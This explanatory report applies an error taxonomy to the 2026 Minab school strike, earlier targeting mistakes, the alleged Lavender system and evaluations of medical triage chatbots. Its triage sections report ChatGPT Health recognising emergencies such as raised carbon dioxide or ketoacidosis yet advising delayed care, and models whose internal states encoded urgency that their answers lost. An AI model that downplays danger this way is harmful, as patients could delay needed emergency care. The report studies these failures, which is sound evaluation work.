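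Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to a few related categories, such as organised resistance groups. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 likewise defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. Military objectives are objects whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

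Some parts of this definition are much easier to observe than others:

| Part of the definition | Example | What an image can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank | Usually enough to identify it |
| Location | A bridge on a supply route | The bridge, but not whether the enemy needs it |
| Use | A school that serves as a headquarters | Some signs, such as guards or antennas |
| Purpose | A hotel that the enemy plans to turn into barracks | Almost nothing, because the use lies in the future |
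| Definite military advantage | Cutting the bridge before an offensive | Nothing about the attacker's own plans |

The last row involves judgement as well as hidden facts. Two officers could agree on every fact about a bridge and still disagree about whether destroying it offers a definite advantage. The answer can also change when the attacker's plan changes, even if nothing changes at the bridge. Training on images could teach a classifier to find bridges very reliably, but it could not teach it which bridges are military objectives.

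Whether a hotel will become a barracks may be a definite fact, recorded in an enemy order that the attacker has never seen. The attacker then has to infer it from intercepted messages, informants and old records. This difficulty differs from vagueness because the concept has a correct value.

### The doubt rule as a threshold

The treaty also specifies what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) similarly requires the attacker, when in doubt, to presume that schools, houses, places of worship and other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are not being used for military action.

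Developers of a driverless car can choose what the car does when a bus's signals are "unknown". For a targeting system, the treaty makes that choice: an unknown school counts as civilian. This amounts to a required threshold on uncertainty. Let q be the probability that a target is a military objective, A the harm of attacking a civilian object by mistake, and M the harm of sparing a military one. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if (1 − q)A is less than qM, which means:

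q > A / (A + M)

If a mistaken attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target, q must exceed 0.95. The treaty contains no such number, and military lawyers do not normally put the question this way. States also disagree about how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

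The threshold protects civilians only if q reflects how uncertain the attacker ought to be. An undated database entry labelled "military" may raise no doubt. Suppose 1% of the buildings in a database of military sites pass into civilian use each year, and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, about 90% of the original entries are still correct (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). With a threshold of 0.95, an entry would be too old to rely on after a little over five years, even if it was certain at first. These figures are invented, but any estimate of q should fall as the record ages.

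Article 57 addresses this problem by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. They must therefore look for uncertainty they haven't yet noticed, whereas the doubt rule governs how they act once they know they are uncertain.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

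The school building had once belonged to the naval base. According to The New York Times (2026), it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near it were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. These images gave strong reasons to doubt the old classification, although no image can prove that a building has no military use. According to Air Force Times, the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

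The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose "target coding" labelled the building as military. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against current imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the DIA had newer information that failed to reach Central Command. The same day, Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, cited two sources who also said the officials preparing the targets appeared to have used old intelligence.

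A later report suggests that somebody may have noticed a problem. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, a news summary posted by LampLighter (2026), cites people familiar with the investigation who said in June that it had found an analyst's missed remarks and intelligence systems that were not connected to one another. If the remarks said that the building was a school, the US military had the correct information but did not get it to the people choosing targets. Connecting the systems would then have been more urgent than collecting newer imagery.

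It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. Just Security describes three impacts. It reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile then hit that room. But a surviving teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. If she is right, there was almost no time to reassess the target between the two.

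### The death toll by source

Reported death tolls differ by more than 20 people, partly because the early counts came before the identification of many of the bodies.

| Source of the figure | When reported | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in Ali and Stewart | March | 150 students |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | March | At least 175 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in Airwars | April | 156, including 120 students and a fetus |
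| Airwars' own count of named victims | October | At least 157, including 123 children |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official toll of 168, which some outlets still use. In July, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) also gave a minimum of 157, so the most detailed counts agree closely.

### Findings so far

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that a military command had held the investigation for months, while leaders put off ordering the intelligence review that normally helps to explain such a strike. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School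 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the findings were nearly complete, but that advisers to the defense secretary had told staff the findings would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest.

The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, rather than being damaged by a stray hit from the attack on the base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

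The mission also gave a different reason for the strike. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This is consistent with the finding about old data, since planners could have had both a wrong label for the building and a report about a person inside it. If the label was the only reason for the strike, changing it to "school" would have removed the target. But if planners were pursuing a commander, they would also have had to consider whether he was there and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

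The legal dispute is mainly about the attackers' state of mind. The mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Just Security, using the preliminary findings, argued that the failure to verify the target violated Article 57, but that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. It argued that a mistake caused by old database entries would not meet that requirement, although a US court-martial could still convict an officer of neglecting a duty. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the mission's reasoning, and Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

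A wrong label is a perception error whether it results from recklessness, carelessness or a mistake that any reasonable person would have made. According to Just Security, the United States judges an attack by whether the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target to be lawful, given the information available at the time. A strike based on a reasonable mistake can therefore be lawful by that standard, even though it involves a perception error. The Minab strike would be hard to defend on this ground because unclassified satellite images of a fixed building were available for years.

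### Did AI choose the school?

US forces used AI in the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence data and supports targeting decisions, helped identify high-priority targets and choose weapons. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

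Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings common in war. The newspaper added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign who also blame humans.

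These statements all come from people who have an interest in the answer or haven't seen all the evidence, and they address only where the error started. Just Security also raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA label and passed it on in a way that made it look more reliable than it was. The label would still be a human mistake, but the software could have contributed by moving the building up a list or by not showing how old the record was.

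The system's logs could help settle this. Investigators would need to know whether the building appeared in Maven's output, what the officers saw beside it, and whether they would have selected it from the DIA list anyway. Without that evidence, the use of AI elsewhere in the campaign is a weak reason to blame AI for this strike, and the officials' statements are a somewhat better reason to doubt that it was the original cause.

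### Three ways to classify a stale record

The case for calling the Minab strike a perception error follows from the definitions. The targeting process set "military objective" to true for the school when the correct value was false. With the correct value, the rule "attack only military objectives" would have prohibited the strike, so the rule was sound and the error changed the verdict. The definition applies even if nobody looked at the school and misread it.

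The error on 28 February can be called a data error as well as a perception error. An old label can cause a perception error, just as a driverless car's outdated map can, even if nobody misperceived anything that day. The label was presumably right when an analyst first entered it, and it became wrong because the building changed. Calling it a data error points to the right repair, since training analysts to recognise schools would not have corrected the label.

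The third view is that the real fault lay in verification. Every large database contains some outdated entries, so a safe targeting process has to catch them before a strike. Deciding whether to check a target is itself a decision under a rule, roughly "if the record is old, get current imagery before approving the target". The same definitions apply to that rule, with "the record is old" as the concept and "check" as the intended verdict:

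| Why nobody checked | Error in the verification step |
|---|---|
| The procedure had no age limit, or waived the check in urgent operations | Specification error |
| The officers took an old record to be recent | Perception error |
| The officers knew that they had to check but did not | Execution error |

US doctrine makes the first row less likely, at least on paper. Just Security cites a joint targeting manual that requires officers to keep target data current and to review all available intelligence instead of simply accepting a database label. But officers may not have followed the written procedure. The New York Times reports that information sometimes goes unverified when events move fast, such as in the opening days of a war. If commanders had come to accept that, they were working under a rule with an exception that isn't in the manual.

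For the strike decision, "verdict-changing perception error caused by stale data" fits the preliminary findings best. The verification step also failed, but the public evidence does not show which row of the table applies to that failure. Finding out matters more for preventing another Minab than classifying the strike decision, because a dependable check would catch outdated labels that nobody has found yet, while correcting this one label would protect only one school.

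In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Several reviewers provide much less protection than their number suggests if each assumes that someone else has checked.

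### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's radar data was only seconds old and showed a real object, but its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no reply to their electronic request for identification and fired in self-defence.

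In its 2004 report on the loss of the aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were much too broad. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also cited other contributory factors, including the crew's training, the battery's poor communications and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

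Under the formulas, this was a verdict-changing perception error. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the system gave that concept the value true for an aircraft. Although the radar worked and the fault lay in written criteria, the error was one of perception because those criteria defined how the system recognised a missile, not what to do about one. If the rule had been "fire at any track that meets these criteria and does not identify itself", its concepts would have had their correct values and the shootdown would have been a specification error.

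An investigator therefore has to settle the wording of the rule before counting errors. In the Patriot case, the repair is the same under either wording. Somebody has to narrow the criteria for identifying a missile, at the risk of missing a real one with an unusual flight path, and newer data would not have helped the crew. In the Minab case, narrower criteria for a military objective would not have helped, because the officers were applying them to an outdated record that still listed the building as part of a base.

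### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized. According to the investigation US Central Command published in April 2016, the aircraft had moved away from its planned position because its crew believed someone had fired a missile at it, and the target's coordinates then led its sensors to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a verbal description of the target and settled on the hospital.

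This was another verdict-changing perception error, because the crew assigned the wrong value to the concept while looking at the scene. Unlike in Minab, a correct record was in the right database. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list. Shortly before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list but did not notice the match.

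The doubt rule should have mattered more in Kunduz than in Minab. An outdated label may have given the planners in Minab no obvious reason to hesitate. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew had coordinates that pointed to a field, and they had matched the building only by its description. Central Command concluded that some of those involved in the Kunduz strike had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

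### What Lavender's 10% error rate counted

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of the system after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found it about 90% accurate in identifying their affiliation with Hamas. The widely repeated 10% error rate comes from this check.

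The Israeli military disputes the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. No outside researcher has been able to examine the sample or the instructions given to those who checked it, so the figure remains an allegation about an internal test.

Even if that test's result is accurate, it counted as errors only people who were not affiliated with Hamas, and affiliation is not the legal criterion for who may be attacked. Hamas also ran a civilian government, so an office worker in one of its ministries could be affiliated with it without being a combatant or taking a direct part in hostilities. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 have no affiliation and another 150 have only civilian roles. The test would report a 10% error rate,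 but the law would protect 250 of them from attack. These numbers are invented, and the real share could be higher or lower.

The 150 civilian workers could be counted as either perception errors or specification errors. If the rule said "target members of the armed wing" and the system treated office workers as members, it made perception errors. If the rule said "target anyone affiliated with Hamas", the system classified the workers correctly and the error was in the specification. Checking only whether the workers were affiliated with Hamas would miss the error in both cases.

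The rate also depends on where the operators set the threshold. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold for what counted as a Hamas operative. A sample checked at a strict threshold would be little evidence of the error rate at a looser one. The rate also leaves out militants whom the system missed and, more importantly, bystanders killed in strikes on people it had marked.

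Abraham's sources described a human check before each strike that often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. Like the remote assistant's answer in the Waymo case, such a check can correct errors only in the concept being checked. It could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had mistaken a man for a militant with the same name.

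## Errors added by the test itself: medical triage

The sample check on Lavender may have missed errors because it covered only affiliation. A test can also report errors that the system did not make. Whether this happens is now disputed in medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Researchers test chatbots on triage by giving them short written cases, called vignettes, and comparing their advice with a standard that doctors set.

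A medical triage test can add errors of its own that can look like failures of the chatbot. The wording of the question can change the chatbot's advice, whoever converts that advice into a score can distort it, and the doctors' standard can differ from H(x), the intended verdict.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They had written 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered false reassurance or false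 alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance.

Each response had to include exactly one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now). Three physicians independently set the correct level from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer:

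| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| B: weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the standard. It chose C each time. It also told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to the emergency room.

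### Naming the danger, then advising delay

Some answers described the emergency but did not recommend emergency care. In one vignette, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The chatbot identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but still chose C, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* quotes several answers that cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In another scenario, the chatbot correctly named diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, but again chose C.

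The chatbot had read the carbon dioxide result, so the failure must have come later, and getting better at reading laboratory results would not fix it. If the chatbot concluded that the patient should go to the emergency room but then printed C, it made an execution error. If it judged the danger too small to count as an emergency, its threshold was too high. The quoted answers fit a high threshold better, because their text also describes the patient as needing prompt care but not in immediate danger.

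The formulas classify a high threshold differently depending on the rule. If the rule is "send every emergency to the emergency room", the chatbot gave the concept "emergency" the wrong value, so it made a verdict-changing perception error even though it read every finding correctly. If the rule is "send every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency room", the chatbot got the concept right but in effect followed a different, worse rule. In either case, developers would lower the threshold or state the rule explicitly.

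This diagnosis relies on the chatbot's own explanations. The prompt asked for the explanation before the letter, so the explanation could have influenced the choice. But a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, provide evidence about thresholds that does not depend on explanations. They tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors were over-triage. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The researchers then fitted a relabelling rule to each chatbot, which might, for example, change some of its Cs to Bs. The rules improved accuracy on reworded versions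 of the same cases without causing more missed emergencies. It is unknown whether the rules would work on new patients.

### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which cover only two medical conditions:

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test findings | 5 of 16 |
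| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The 64 responses also provide much less information than responses about 64 different patients would, because changing the patient's race or insurance rarely changed the advice. A reviewer made this point before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

In response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health answered all 128 of these prompts correctly. Including them would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails real users, because that depends on which emergencies they bring to it. The original four vignettes are better evidence that it can fail when a patient is deteriorating but does not yet look desperately ill.

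### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used only the baseline condition, a white man with no misleading remarks or obstacles to care, but varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

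| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but under-triage on the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. Two language models had converted the free-text answers into letters, and every answer they scored as under-triage was a C ("within 24–48 hours"). Many of these answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test findings, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring models chose C because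 the scale has no level between C and "now" and they had instructions to ignore conditional advice.

A physician who reviewed two such answers agreed that C was the literal recommendation but considered it appropriate and safe. At least some of the 50% is therefore due to the scoring. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported.

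An earlier experiment by the same group found that requiring models to answer with a letter can also cause failures. It used an asthma case the group wrote with the help of language models. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose a letter, they sent the patient to the emergency room in 16%, 24% and 0% of 25 runs, respectively. When they could answer in free text, all three did so every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

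The three models may have reached the right conclusion and then picked the wrong letter, which would be an execution error caused by the format. But the models generated a new response for each format, so having to choose a letter may have changed their judgement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. They have also withdrawn an earlier claim that natural conversation generally "rescues" triage, because free text did slightly worse than letters on the original cases.

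In the companion study *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the publicly available internal values of three smaller models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from those values whether a case was an emergency. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a random emergency above a random non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance. While the models were reading the case, the AUC was at least 0.95 in both answer formats. When the models began their answers, it had fallen to 0.80–0.88 in two of them and to about 0.5 in the third.

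This suggests that the models had information about urgency that their answers did not fully reflect. The evidence is only correlational, because the classifier can detect information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered internal features associated with the format in one model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

### The original team's defence

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have answered the replication directly, but during peer review they had already defended requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter. One reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that letters made the scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they had not tried other prompts. They also argued that tidy, complete vignettes probably make triage easier than it is with real users.

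OpenAI has argued the reverse, with a spokesperson telling Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. But conversation doesn't always help. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults played out medical scenarios, some with a chatbot's help. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers entered the full scenarios, but only 34% when participants described the scenarios themselves, partly because participants left out important details. The trial did not involve ChatGPT Health, but it shows that a test with complete vignettes can make a chatbot look better than it is in use.

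Two members of the original team later helped run the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. Both systems had to answer by choosing from the same letters, so the format alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52%. The two systems may still have reacted differently to the format, as the Claude and Gemini models did.

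The 33 failures are not equally strong evidence against ChatGPT Health:

- The five on ketoacidosis with test findings are the strongest. The six models in the replication sent this patient to the emergency room every time, in all four formats.
- The 13 on asthma with test findings are weaker. The six models always chose D when they had to give a letter, but the physician who audited the replication did not think that D was the only defensible answer for the asthma cases.
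- The 15 on asthma without test findings are the weakest. The other models also mostly chose less urgent care in every format, so these failures may reflect a disputed standard or a weakness that many models share.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide. This finding does not depend on how anyone scored a letter, although the prompt's wording may have affected whether the banner appeared.

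### When cost stands in for need

Test design can also hide errors, particularly when the system and its test use the same stand-in for what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

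The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of that group from 18% to 47%.

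The rule "help the patients with the highest expected costs" contained a specification error, because its purpose was to help those with the greatest need. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have selected the wrong patients. A test that used actual costs as its reference labels would have given the program a high score and missed this error.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, this version reduced the measured disparity by 84%. The fix changed what the program predicted, and the developers could keep most of the data and methods.

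### A sepsis model that detected too little

Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of those stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

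These were perception errors, and moving the threshold would not have fixed them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported, so it often ranked patients without sepsis above those with it. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but added many false alarms. The psychiatric chatbots' errors were easier to fix because the chatbots mostly ranked the cases well and needed only different thresholds.

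Epic released a revised model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. In 2024, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found that the original model did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. Some of the model's inputs reflected what clinicians were already doing, so a test that included later scores gave the model credit for detecting sepsis that clinicians already suspected.

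### Checks before blaming the model

A triage test needs several checks before anyone attributes its errors to the model:

1. **Vary the format.** Testers should run the same cases with different wording and different forms of answer, changing one at a time. They should check that a rewritten case contains the same facts. A physician who reviewed the patient-style rewrites in the replication had eight of the 60 replaced because they altered the content or its urgency.
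2. **Score the whole answer.** The scale should have places for same-day care, conditional advice and refusals. OpenEvidence declined to give a level in 65 of its 960 responses, and Jia and colleagues counted these separately. If language models do the scoring, clinicians should check a sample without seeing the models' scores.
3. **Test the standard.** Clinicians who did not write the cases should rate them independently. In the psychiatric test, two clinicians agreed on the level only 63% of the time on average. The share of missed emergencies was 8.1% by the clinicians' ratings, compared with 5.5% by the researchers' labels.
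4. **Count distinct emergencies.** Repeating one asthma case 16 times does not show how a system handles other emergencies. The mix of cases also matters. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy on a set in which half of the cases needed immediate care, so a system that always said "go now" would have scored 50%.
5. **Score recognition separately from advice.** *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does this for respiratory questions. In 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5 named all the warning signs 44 times and under-triaged four times. Testers should also report how many of the under-triaged responses had named the signs, since those point to a threshold or execution error.
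6. **Allow questions.** Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask for more information and giving it scripted replies. Every model then gets the same facts if it asks for them, and a failure to ask becomes visible.
7. **Check for stand-ins and late credit.** The standard should measure what the system is for, such as health need instead of cost, and should count a warning only if it comes early enough to help.
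8. **Test the product that patients use.** Its hidden instructions and safeguards can make it behave differently from the underlying model. Testers should also record the date, because companies update their products. The ChatGPT Health results describe the system as it was in January 2026.

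## Measuring each error rate

Testers can estimate all three rates from one sample of cases: p for verdict-changing perception errors, s for specification errors, and b for cases with both. They have to collect every label on the same cases, because separate samples for the classifier and the rule would leave b unknown.

### Auditing a sample

For the school-bus rule, an audit would go as follows:

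1. Draw encounters at random from the car's driving logs, counting each meeting with a stopped school bus as one case.
2. Record the concept values that the system gave to the rule.
3. Have labellers set a reference label for each concept without seeing the system's values.
4. Run the rule on the system's values and again on the reference labels.
5. Have a separate panel decide what the car should have done, given the rule's purpose, without seeing the rule's answer.
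6. Compare the three verdicts. A difference between the two runs of the rule counts towards p, a difference between the rule's verdict on the reference labels and the panel's verdict counts towards s, and a case with both differences counts towards b.

Labellers who see the system's output tend to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked paid annotators to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.47 when judged against the majority labels of annotators who worked unaided, but the same labels scored 0.79 when judged against annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, so the effect is probably weaker for something like flashing lamps. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators saw a language model's answers only after making their first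 judgement. The model's answers included some examples that the annotators had overlooked. An audit could also reveal the system's output after the first judgement, if it kept the first labels on record.

The panel in step 5 should be separate because people answer differently when a judgement depends on the answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of people who saw 2,000 items in each of four settings. One group said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a school meal, and the researchers then applied a rule banning those features. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Applying the rule to the first group's answers produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets.

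In an audit, a gap like that would look like a high rate of specification errors. But the people judging violations were also less likely to report the features themselves, so they may have been reading the concepts more narrowly instead of rejecting the rule. Someone should read a sample of the mismatches before attributing the gap to the rule. The wording of the question also matters, because a panel asked "Does this break the rule?" has to apply the rule, while a panel asked "What should the car have done?" has to give the intended verdict.

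The table gives invented results for an audit of 1,000 encounters in which the only verdicts are "stop" and "proceed":

| Finding | Cases | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-changing perception error (p) | 33 | 3.3% | 2.3–4.6% |
| Specification error (s) | 45 | 4.5% | 3.3–6.0% |
| Both errors (b) | 9 | 0.9% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Wrong verdict | 60 | 6.0% | 4.6–7.7% |

The system misread at least one concept in 112 encounters, and this changed the rule's verdict in 33 of them. Comparing the system's verdicts with the panel's gives 60 wrong verdicts, which matches the earlier formula (33 + 45 − 2 × 9). If the two errors were independent, one or two encounters would have had both. Nine did, which suggests a common cause, such as the barriers on the highway route.

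### What a test without failures can show

The intervals in the table are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. Their upper end is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a count as low as the one observed. For a one-sided 95% bound, this is the error rate at which a count that low would have a 5% chance of occurring.

The calculation is simple if the system never fails. At a true failure rate of u, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

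u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The 3 comes from using 95% confidence (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0), and at 90% confidence it is 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, accordingly finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

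Much lower bounds require far more trials. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes a loading school bus less than once in a million encounters, testers need about three million encounters without a failure, or about 4.7 million with a single failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each met one stopped bus per school day would take 1,000 school days, more than five school years, to reach three million encounters, and its software would change many times in that period. Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the bound looks good enough, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

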